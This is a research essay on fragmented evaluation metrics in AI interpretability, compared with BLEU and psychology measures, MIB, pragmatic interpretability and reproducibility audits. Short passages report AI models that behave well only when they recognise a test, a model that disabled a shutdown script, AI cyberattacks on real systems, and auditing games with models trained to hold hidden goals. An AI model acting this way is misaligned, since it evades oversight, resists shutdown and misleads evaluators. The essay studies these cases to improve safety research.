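An annual competition doesn't explain why machine translation kept reusing BLEU, because BLEU was already six years old when the competition began. The machine translation conference WMT has run a shared task for metrics since 2008, according to *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025). Teams submit metrics, and the organisers check how well the scores match human ratings of the same translations. The task was still running in 2025, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that year's results. The competition gives people a reason to invent metrics, and it has been a major source of unused ones. Of the 108 that Marie and colleagues counted, 79 came from this shared task.

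WMT does provide human ratings that help researchers find out which metrics are good. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) points out that most other kinds of text generation have no comparable supply. Yet researchers in those areas have converged on old metrics too. Yang and colleagues found that BLEU is the most common automatic metric for dialogue systems, where a good reply may share no words with the one a person wrote. A field can therefore agree on a metric without human ratings, although the ratings help researchers discover when that metric is poor.

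The remaining explanation is that BLEU was convenient and had an early lead. BLEU needs only two pieces of text, so anyone can score the output of any system, including a private one. A faithfulness metric needs access to the model, and its user has to decide what to delete and what to put in its place. Once most papers reported BLEU, an author who dropped it could no longer compare results with earlier work. Marie and colleagues suspect that this is largely why researchers ignored the newer metrics, and that a difference of one BLEU point seemed easier to interpret than a difference on an unfamiliar scale. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the dates and BLEU's spread to dialogue better than the others do. Public code alone doesn't explain reuse, since the deletion test for images also has public code and researchers keep changing it.

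### Psychology

Psychologists mostly measure things like anxiety or job satisfaction with questionnaires and tests. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) found that most of these measures appear in only one or two studies. The title refers to an old joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because nobody wants to use anyone else's. Elson and colleagues blame researchers who promote their own brands, the difficulty of finding existing measures in a scattered literature, and the creation of new measures for its own sake.

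Names are as unreliable here as in interpretability. One database lists 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale", while other tests measure the same thing under different names. Researchers also drop or reword questions but keep the original name, much as several interpretability papers kept the name of the deletion metric while computing something else. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* adds that poor reporting makes existing measures hard to reuse. It found this problem both in original studies and in the large projects that tried to replicate them.

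In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two databases covering about 30 years and found that psychology is becoming more fragmented. *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025) reports that in work psychology, the number of constructs (the qualities measures are supposed to capture) has more than doubled since 2013.

The online supplement *A fragmented field* puts a number on the fragmentation of each subfield:

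D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is a measure's share of all uses, and the sum runs over every measure. D is the number of equally popular measures that would give the same spread. With two measures, D is 2 if each has half of the uses and about 1.4 if one has 90%. The supplement reports a D of 132 for cognitive psychology, 499 for health and clinical psychology, and 919 for personality and social psychology.

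Clinical psychology has both standard tests and a clutter of others. Elson and colleagues name seven tests with more than 10,000 recorded uses each, and note that widely used tests are almost all clinical. The review *Toward Digital Self-Monitoring of Mental Health in the General Population* found that three questionnaires made up 46% of the uses of 24 instruments across 147 studies, though it covered only instruments released before 2010 and so couldn't detect newer competitors. Yet clinical psychology's D is higher than cognitive psychology's. This may be partly because it measures more kinds of things, since D rises with the number of topics even if each topic has one standard test. But clinical psychology also resembles machine translation in showing that a field can keep inventing metrics and still have a common one. In machine translation, one metric appeared in nearly every paper while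 almost a hundred others went unused.

Clinicians may have converged on the same tests because they need to compare one patient's score with other people's, and they can't do that with a test nobody else has used. Interpretability researchers rarely face that kind of demand from outside the field.

*Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues, 2024) replies to the toothbrush paper. It argues that a measure often has to change to suit a new language, culture or age group, and that rival theories need rival measures. Psychopathy has many measures partly because psychologists disagree about what it is. The paper also argues that variety can strengthen a finding. Tests of general mental ability are among the most numerous in psychology, and because their results largely agree, psychologists are more confident that they measure something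 real.

This last argument is the strongest, but it depends on the measures agreeing. Faithfulness metrics often rank the same explanations differently, so having many of them doesn't support the idea that they measure one thing. Checking for agreement also requires someone to apply several measures to the same cases and compare the results, which is impossible if most measures are abandoned after one paper.

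Iliescu and colleagues also expect competition to eliminate poor measures, since researchers tend to abandon them when better ones are available. In machine translation, however, BLEU outlasted dozens of metrics that had beaten it in tests. As a remedy, both sides support an open repository that describes measures in a machine-readable format. Elson and colleagues would also have journals reject studies that use a new measure without evidence from separate data that it works.

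### What agreement on a weak metric costs

When a whole field uses the same metric, everyone can rank the wrong system first. In WMT's 2020 competition for translating Japanese into English, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 BLEU and the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system scored 25.5, a statistically significant difference. But Tohoku-AIP-NTT was slightly ahead on chrF, which compares sequences of characters, and human judges also ranked it first. Marie and colleagues note that most papers would have treated a BLEU gap of that size as clear evidence that NiuTrans was better.

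A single bad sentence can also change a BLEU score substantially. Replacing one sentence of the Tohoku-AIP-NTT output with the same token repeated 10,000 times lowered its score from 25.5 to 18.7. A significance test correctly found no reliable difference between the two versions, but the share of papers running such tests had dropped sharply since 2016.

Many of the comparisons between papers were also unreliable. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the papers compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier work, often without checking that both teams had prepared the text the same way. Marie and colleagues took one system's translations from Chinese and changed only how they split the text into words and handled punctuation. BLEU rose from 36.6 to 39.5, a bigger gain than many papers report for a new method.

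Researchers often couldn't correct all the old results at once either, because papers didn't record their settings and nobody can rescore an old system without its translations. Since 2018, the tool SacreBLEU has standardised the calculation and printed a signature that lists the settings, so two scores with the same signature are comparable. Of the 341 papers with BLEU scores that Cavalin and colleagues counted, 183 referred to SacreBLEU. Machine translation therefore needed a second round of agreement, on code and settings, about 16 years after the first.

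It is uncertain how weak BLEU is. Cavalin and colleagues compared metrics with two sets of human ratings from WMT's 2023 competition. Computing BLEU for each sentence and averaging the results gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.73, compared with about 0.92 for COMET on both. The usual method, which pools the matches over the whole test set, gave 0.43 and roughly zero. These lower correlations look suspicious, because pooled BLEU on random resamples of a test set should average close to pooled BLEU on the full set, but the scores averaged across systems were 0.43 and 0.29 respectively. A mistake in the full-set calculation would explain the gap, so the near-zero correlation is weak evidence against BLEU. The difference between sentence-averaged BLEU and COMET doesn't depend on that calculation.

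Some researchers have a good reason to keep BLEU, because neural metrics such as COMET cover only the hundred or so languages with the most data, out of nearly 7,000. But this can't explain much of BLEU's dominance, since Marie and colleagues observe that translation papers mostly use the same few language pairs, almost always with English on one side.

Psychology also has a popular measure of doubtful quality. The Implicit Association Test is meant to detect attitudes that people don't report, but *the measurement crisis* argues that what it measures is still unclear. Researchers had cited the test about 18,000 times by December 2024, though some of those citations are presumably critical.

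A flawed metric can still help a field advance. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The article's main example is ImageNet, an image classification benchmark on which a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012, setting off the current wave of deep learning. Translation systems also improved greatly while researchers were using BLEU to evaluate them, although nobody can say how much faster or slower they would have improved with a better metric.

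Interpretability researchers would have more trouble than translation researchers noticing that they had settled on a poor metric. People who know both languages can judge a translation, and their ratings eventually exposed BLEU's weaknesses. Even those ratings have to be used carefully. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh et al., 2025) found that WMT's standard way of comparing metrics with human ratings favours metrics that reward preserved meaning over those that reward natural wording. But human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness, so if interpretability researchers all adopted one faithfulness metric, they would have no equivalent ratings to check it against.

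## Is the field converging on shared standards?

Interpretability researchers have started to build shared standards, and the best of these specify most of the choices that otherwise make faithfulness scores hard to compare. So far there is little evidence that many teams use them. The goals of the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also converged, since both now want to show that their work helps with practical safety problems, but there is little sign that they work on the same problems.

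### What MIB fixes

The most thorough attempt at a shared standard is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. It was built because researchers usually compared new methods with old ones through improvised tests. Its 23 authors come from a dozen universities and research groups, and none listed an AI company as an affiliation. Some had helped develop tests of their own, InterpBench and RAVEL, and were still willing to work on a common one.

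MIB has two tracks. The circuit localization track compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The causal variable localization track compares methods for finding where a model holds a particular piece of information, such as which name occurs twice in a sentence.

Both tracks use the Mary-and-John sentences, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because many researchers had studied them, and the other two because hardly anyone had. If everyone works on the same task, methods may improve only on that task.

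MIB pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual input. To test a circuit, it replaces everything outside the circuit with the values from the counterfactual input. The counterfactual input therefore partly defines the task. If the one for a Mary-and-John sentence contains a random third name, the circuit only has to prefer "Mary" to that name, which is a different problem from preferring "Mary" to "John". MIB also fixes the formula for faithfulness, using the ratio that subtracts the empty circuit's score, and measures behaviour with the logit difference.

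Researchers can still choose what their circuits are made of. Arad and colleagues explain that the benchmark measures circuit size in connections, so a circuit of single neurons can be compared with a circuit of attention heads on the same scale. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all of its outgoing connections, and keeping half of the numbers in its output counts as keeping half of those connections.

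Teams upload their circuits, and the benchmark scores them on a private test set. The Mary-and-John sentences in that set use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Every circuit is scored with the same code, data and settings, which is the strictest of the four degrees of reuse.

### Two scores for a circuit

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task. Others wanted every component with a strong effect, including those that push towards the wrong answer. MIB has a score for each goal:

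CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit a method finds when allowed to keep a fraction *k* of the model's connections, and f is its faithfulness. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between that curve and a perfect match at 1, so 0 is best. Because both metrics cover a range of circuit sizes, researchers don't have to pick one size at which to compare methods.

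In an invented example with only three sizes, the two scores pick different winners:

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| **CMD** | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Method B finds a circuit that does the task better than the full model, which improves its CPR score but worsens its CMD score. If faithfulness never rises above 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR, so both scores rank methods the same way.

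The real benchmark uses ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and joins the points with straight lines. Large circuits dominate the score because the stretch from 50% to 100% covers half of the horizontal axis. A method that fails completely up to 50% still gets a CMD of 0.75, and random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75. A method whose circuits are worthless at 2% of the connections and below, but perfect from 5% upwards, gets about 0.035. That score looks nearly perfect, even though the method fails on the smallest circuits, which are the ones people have some hope of understanding.

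MIB also includes a model with a known circuit, trained the same way as those in InterpBench. On this model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. These scores don't match the CMD scores very well. EAP, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's value, scored 0.78 when the replacements were averages. A refined version using counterfactual inputs, EAP-IG-inputs, scored 0.71. But on the ordinary models, the refined version had the better CMD in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task. It may have had an advantage there, because MIB's test also replaces values with those from counterfactual inputs. With only one model whose circuit is known, it is hard to tell which result to trust.

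### The 2025 shared task

A benchmark becomes a standard only if researchers submit methods to it. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, used the MIB benchmark for a shared task in 2025, and Arad and colleagues report that four teams submitted ten methods. Three of those teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. One combined the scores of several existing methods, another kept only connections whose effect consistently had the same sign across samples of the data, and the third scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections.

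The table compares the CMD scores of the first two approaches with those of the best existing method on each combination of model and task. Lower scores are better, and a dash means the team had no score.

| Model and task | Best existing method | Combined methods (best of three) | Consistent connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
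| Gemma-2, names | 0.03 | – | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1, names | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1, arithmetic | 0.00 | – | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.06 | – | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | 0.09 | – | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2, easier science | 0.04 | – | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1, easier science | 0.11 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1, harder science | 0.18 | – | – |

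The organisers describe all the submissions as better than or comparable to the strongest existing methods. That is generous for CMD, where the approach based on consistent connections beat the best existing method on two of its nine combinations of task and model, tied on two and lost on five, once by a wide margin. The comparison is demanding because the best existing method varies from row to row, but most of the gaps are only 0.01 and the table gives no margin of error. The improvement is clearer on CPR, where combining methods gave the highest score for all three task and model pairs the team entered. On the Mary-and-John task with Qwen-2.5, it scored 1.88, against 1.63 for the best existing method.

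The gaps in the table are a bigger problem. Only three of the eleven combinations have CPR scores from all three teams, and those involve the two smallest models. The shared task therefore mostly allowed direct comparisons between each team and the organisers' baselines.

The two scores can also describe different circuits. On Gemma-2 and the Mary-and-John task, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR, or average faithfulness, of 3.20 and a CMD, or average distance of faithfulness from 1, of 0.04. If faithfulness averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.20, so the two scores must come from different circuits, presumably chosen from the same ranking of connections by different rules. A team that wants a circuit that both performs well and matches the model can't tell from these scores whether the method found one.

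The organisers left the leaderboard open after the event. One competition with four teams is only a start compared with machine translation's long-running competition.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary dimensions

MIB's best-known finding comes from its second track, which scores methods by the swaps that researchers use in causal abstraction. Each method converts the model's activity in its own way before a swap.

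Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. DAS learns a linear map by training on examples of how each swap should change the answer. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the individual values in the model's activations, which need no conversion.

The SAE's loss to DAS is not surprising, because DAS trains on the variable in question and an SAE doesn't. Its tie with the model's ordinary dimensions is harder to dismiss, because those weren't trained on the variable either. On this test, adding an SAE brought no benefit over using those dimensions directly. The test covered only variables that a researcher had already named, so it doesn't show whether SAEs are good at finding things nobody was looking for.

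In the shared task, one team entered this track with two methods and achieved large improvements using non-linear maps. These gains need a check that the first track doesn't, because Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores with flexible maps even on random networks. The private test set protects against maps that memorise examples, but the gains would be more convincing if the same maps failed on a copy of each model with random weights.

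### Other benchmarks and toolkits

Other shared evaluations are narrower. Mueller and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks compare methods of one kind, as SAEBench does for sparse autoencoders, or use particular tasks and models, as RAVEL does.

RAVEL, the causal editing test that SAEBench includes, has the clearest record of reuse. The 2025 shared task also added it to MIB's second track, with 100,000 training examples about the countries, continents and languages of cities. Two benchmarks with different purposes therefore use RAVEL, although their RAVEL scores aren't necessarily comparable.

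Researchers outside the team that built SAEBench have used it, including in the two 2025 papers on data whitening and on compressed models. In 2026, Chanin audited SAEBench and found some of its metrics unreliable. The audit was possible only because the metrics exist as public code with default settings, so the criticism is also a sign that SAEBench is functioning as a standard.

AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, compares methods for steering a language model towards a concept, including plain prompting. For feature attributions, Quantus is a toolkit with code for many metrics, while OpenXAI also provides datasets and trained models. This difference matters for comparability because a toolkit leaves the settings to the user, so two papers that both used Quantus could still have incomparable scores.

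Nobody seems to have counted how many papers from 2026 ran any of these benchmarks. Anyone counting them would have to separate papers that kept a benchmark's defaults from those that used only some of its code.

### A card and a platform

Two proposals from 2026 would leave researchers free to choose their metrics but make the choices easier to see. The evaluation card by Gipiškis and Kurasova is a four-part form. The first part names the metric, the property it measures and its level in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. The second lists the kinds of model and data it applies to and all its assumptions. The third links to the code, summarises any tests of the metric, describes how a bad explanation could score well and lists known failures. The last covers related metrics and what to do when they disagree.

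That last entry is unusual and useful. In the filled-in example for the deletion test, the advice is to trust deletion over insertion for finding the features a model can't do without, for instance when auditing it for failures. A reader who sees two conflicting scores would at least know which one the inventors thought relevant.

Gipiškis and Kurasova modelled the card on model cards and datasheets, which are now common ways to document AI models and datasets. They suggest attaching it to the reproducibility checklists that large conferences already use, and storing it in a format that software can read. A language model could fill in the factual entries, while authors would write those that need judgement, such as the risk of gaming. Gipiškis and Kurasova expect a requirement enforced by reviewers to work best.

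The card is meant for papers that introduce a metric, so it does little about papers that borrow one and change it without saying so. It also doesn't fix any settings. Its example for the deletion test mentions zeros, average values and blurring as possible replacements for the missing pixels, without specifying which to use. Two teams could follow the same card and still produce scores that can't be compared. Gipiškis and Kurasova call the card a minimal standard and acknowledge that it can't establish whether one paper's "faithfulness" means the same as another's "fidelity".

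Lan and colleagues propose a website for continuous review of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers would post replications, negative results and corrections too small for a paper, along with the code. Other pages would list proposed guidelines, such as a test every circuit should pass, and users would debate them, linking to evidence. Points that survive the debate could become rules for professional auditors.

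Their main example is an audit of an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study's data, controls and code are sound, but it measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had seemed important have little or no effect.

Suppose a model gives logits of 2 to "urgent", 2 to "not urgent" and 3 to "unclear", so the probability of "urgent" is 21%. Changing one component lowers the logit for "unclear" to 0 and leaves the others alone. The probability of "urgent" rises to 47%, but "urgent" and "not urgent" are still equally likely. A researcher who measured only the probability could mistake the rise for a shift from "not urgent" to "urgent". If a guideline required reporting the difference between those two logits, the researcher would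 see before publication that it had stayed at 0.

The proposal also tries to give researchers a reason to check each other's results, which takes time and earns little credit. Users of the site would build up a public record of their reviews and replications, much as programmers do with code. That might help, but Lan and colleagues haven't yet built the site or recruited its users, and without reviewers, corrections would get lost there too. Lan and colleagues cite standards in other fields as precedents, such as MIAME, which lists what biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

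### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Another response is to judge explanations by whether they are useful rather than by how well they score. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up its ambition of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which have objective results on today's models. Success on a proxy task should be evidence of progress toward a real goal in AI safety.

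The team learned this lesson from SAEs, which it worked on for much of 2024. It judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with few active latents, and its designs kept improving on that measure. But as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains, nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier using a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, and this was mostly false. They concluded that SAEs are good for discovering unexpected things in a model but seldom the best tool for studying something already identified, and they moved most of their effort elsewhere.

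Their leading example of a practical success is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour found a rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted the direction in the model's activity that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda also opened a talk on the new approach, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with this case.

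Anthropic's own team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on a complete account of how models work and now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is a series of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI models on real systems, after which investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

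Anthropic and DeepMind thus agree about the purpose of the work, but that agreement doesn't give them shared tests. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a goal and a proxy task for each project, which could lead to as many tasks as there are projects. Many of the problems Anthropic studies arise from incidents with its own models, and outsiders can't rerun an investigation of a private model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also uses objective tasks differently from DeepMind. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but not as a guide during research.

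The best candidate for a shared practical task is the auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others who don't know the goal try to find it. The DeepMind team cites this as a proxy task that tests understanding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an automated version used at Anthropic. The paper's method translates a model's activity into a written description, and AI agents equipped with it investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it. This kind of result is easy to interpret, and other teams could repeat it on an open model. But Szablewski and colleagues found that success at such games depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, so teams would need to share the models as well as the rules.

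Practical tasks can also show that a simpler method works better than an interpretability tool, which a faithfulness score can't. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the DeepMind team started by reading the model's written reasoning and never had to look inside the network. Conflicting instructions seemed to be confusing the model, and it always complied once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority.

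Critics of this approach worry that success on the task may not mean progress toward the goal. The DeepMind team acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector would do well on a test full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own tasks. The forum review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the team doesn't specify who should do this, when, or how. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, rejects the compromise: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

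The review's objection is stronger, and it also supports sharing tasks. If only one team uses a task, only that team is likely to notice when the task stops measuring the right thing. But there may be few people to share the work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability.

### Is it too early for standards?

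Some researchers think the field should wait before setting shared standards. Lan and colleagues respond to several versions of this view. They agree that nobody is yet sure what good experimental practice looks like, but argue that early drafts would still expose disagreements, and that by the time of a later attempt the literature might be too large and varied to organise.

That reply is sound for written guidelines, which people can revise at any time. It works less well for a benchmark, because changing the formula means old scores can't be compared with new ones, while keeping it risks repeating what happened with BLEU, which stayed in use despite better metrics. MIB has already made choices that someone may regret, such as giving large circuits most of the weight. A benchmark that stores the submitted circuits could at least rescore old entries under a new formula.

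Another objection is that techniques change too fast. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as steering and circuit discovery have lasted. The history of SAEs suggests that both sides are partly right. A benchmark that scores only SAEs loses much of its value when a leading team turns to other methods. MIB is less exposed to this problem because it can rank SAEs, DAS and future methods on the same tasks.

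Some people also fear that standards will narrow what researchers study. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that AI researchers gave up trying to understand intelligence when they began to optimise for measurable results. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

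Lan and colleagues respond to the same fear by promising that their guidelines would be few and flexible. That flexibility makes the guidelines easier to accept but limits what they can achieve. If a rule only requires authors to report their ablation settings, they can still choose different settings, and the resulting scores can't be compared directly.

However, researchers can use shared scores without giving up their own metrics. A team with a new circuit method could report CPR and CMD on MIB's open models alongside its preferred metric and explain why the results differ. Companies that develop methods on private models can also release versions for open ones. Anthropic has done this with its written-description method, so other researchers can test it on tasks that Anthropic didn't choose.

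## What does fragmentation cost AI safety research?

Fragmentation has wasted interpretability researchers' time and left contradictory explanations of the same behaviour unresolved for months. There is much less evidence that it has harmed decisions about AI safety. Developers use interpretability tools when they assess new models, but mostly to investigate particular behaviours, and outsiders can't compare the results between companies.

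### Two explanations of the same network

The best-documented case is a dispute about a very small network, which Lan and colleagues use to open their call for auditing. The network's task is to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must name the single shuffle, ab, that does the work of both. (Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group.)

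Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. The network would then score each possible answer c:

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In one representation that the networks often learn, the matrices are 4 × 4 and the trace is the number of cards a shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. If c is the right answer, undoing it after ab returns all five cards to their places, so the score is 4. If c differs from the right answer by a swap of two cards, only three cards return, so the score is 2.

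In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same experiment and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron checks one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether the card that starts in position 1 ends in position 5. This happens only if the second shuffle moves a card to position 5 from the position where the first shuffle left that card. The first shuffle adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on where it puts the card. The second adds the negative of the number for the position from which it moves a card to position 5.

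If the two positions match, the numbers cancel. If the first shuffle leaves the card in position 2 and the second moves the card in position 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron becomes active, which means the card did not end in position 5. A negative sum also means a mismatch, but the neuron outputs 0 for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, are enough to identify the shuffle. The shuffles that move a given card to a given position form a coset.

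### What each team measured

Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the network's outputs and internal activity the matrices explained. In their main network, scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the 4 × 4 product matrix, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

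Stander and colleagues measured how constant a neuron's value is within each coset:

C = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (total variance)

A score near 0 means the neuron treats all the shuffles in a coset alike. They trained 228 networks on shuffles of five or six cards and searched for the best-fitting cosets for every neuron. Over 99% of the neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 0.000001. They also replaced the neurons' usual activation function with one that turns negative sums into positive ones. If the coset account is right, this should help, because a negative sum also signals a mismatch. The loss fell much further with the new function.

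Researchers could not settle the dispute from the outputs. Suppose a network using cosets gives each answer c one point for every card that c and ab put in the same place. That total is always the trace plus 1, so this network produces the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this and argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. They could not replicate the rest, except in a simple case with 1 × 1 matrices.

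### How the conflict was resolved

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were true of the same neurons but neither explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in a representation can rearrange a small set of vectors, just as shuffles rearrange cards, and the 4 × 4 representation above has a set of five such vectors. A neuron's value depends on which of the five a shuffle's matrix selects. The value is therefore a simple function of the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and constant within each coset, as Stander and colleagues had found.

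This also explained a puzzle in the original results of Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one 4 × 4 representation more often than another of the same size. The one learned more often has a set of 5 vectors and needs at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs a set of 10 vectors and at least 10² = 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning them into guarantees of accuracy, a method they took from earlier work on a different task. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network. It then calculates the margin by which the copy scores the right answer above the others, and an upper limit on the difference between the copy's outputs and the real network's. The real network must be right on any input where the margin is larger than that limit. The share of such inputs is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and a good explanation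 should produce a high guarantee in less time than it takes to run the network on every input.

They trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. Checking the networks with the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, with close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix account didn't yield a useful guarantee either, because it left the multiplication step as a black box.

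A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might turn the coset account into a better program. Their own explanation covers only about half of the 100 networks, although all of them had both properties that the earlier teams measured. A network could therefore score well on both earlier metrics while nobody fully understood it. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results moved in the same direction, so those interventions were weak evidence for cosets.

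The two original studies can be compared, since both teams used the same task and type of network, and Wu and colleagues could check both sets of findings on one set of networks. Lan and colleagues go too far when they describe the studies as incomparable because of inconsistent methods. Comparison was difficult because each team had mainly scored a property its own explanation predicted. The third paper came 20 months after the first, and Stander and colleagues write that understanding the disagreement "required extensive effort", even for a network with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

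Later work has built on these findings. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron in a simplified network towards a single representation, with much of the matrix structure that Wu and colleagues had observed. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to a kind of multiplication that can't always be undone. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats coset computations as one level of a larger algorithm. Conflicting results did not stop progress here, but researchers could easily rebuild the network and had exact mathematics to work with.

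### Rerunning thirty projects

Findings can also fail to build on each other because nobody can reproduce them. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a mechanistic interpretability project, reruns its code and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The questions cover whether the conclusions match the results (coherence), whether the code runs and a fresh attempt gives similar numbers (reproducibility), and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data (generalisability).

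Of the 30 projects tested, more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. However, AI agents produced 20 of them, ten by replicating published findings and ten by investigating open questions. Human researchers produced only the other ten, so these percentages don't describe the published literature.

The scoring was also strict. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times and counted an item as failed if the project failed it in any run. If an item had a 10% chance of being failed by mistake in each run, it would fail overall 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Some failures were minor, such as duplicated code or an error that the AI researcher fixed in the next step.

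The most common coherence failure was reporting no measure of statistical uncertainty. All 20 AI-generated projects and four of the ten human projects failed this item. That is 24 of 30, or 80%, so this item alone could account for the whole coherence figure. Across all items, human projects did only slightly better, passing 79%, compared with about 75% for AI-generated projects.

Some of the failures were serious. One AI-generated project reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms, but the rerun gave 0.72. The project had tested only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. Another concluded that its results "strongly supported" a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. Among the human projects, one repository lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

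Three of the study's authors checked the projects by hand, one person per project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they had identified and 51 they had missed. It agreed with them on more than 80% of the items.

The study documents a problem with reproducibility, which is different from fragmentation. A project can have broken code or be perfectly reproducible, whether or not anyone else uses its metric. Bai and colleagues chose mechanistic interpretability partly because it has "relatively standardized methodological patterns". Researchers tend to run the same kinds of experiment, but an unstated setting can change the score, as the acronym project shows.

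### Interpretability in system cards

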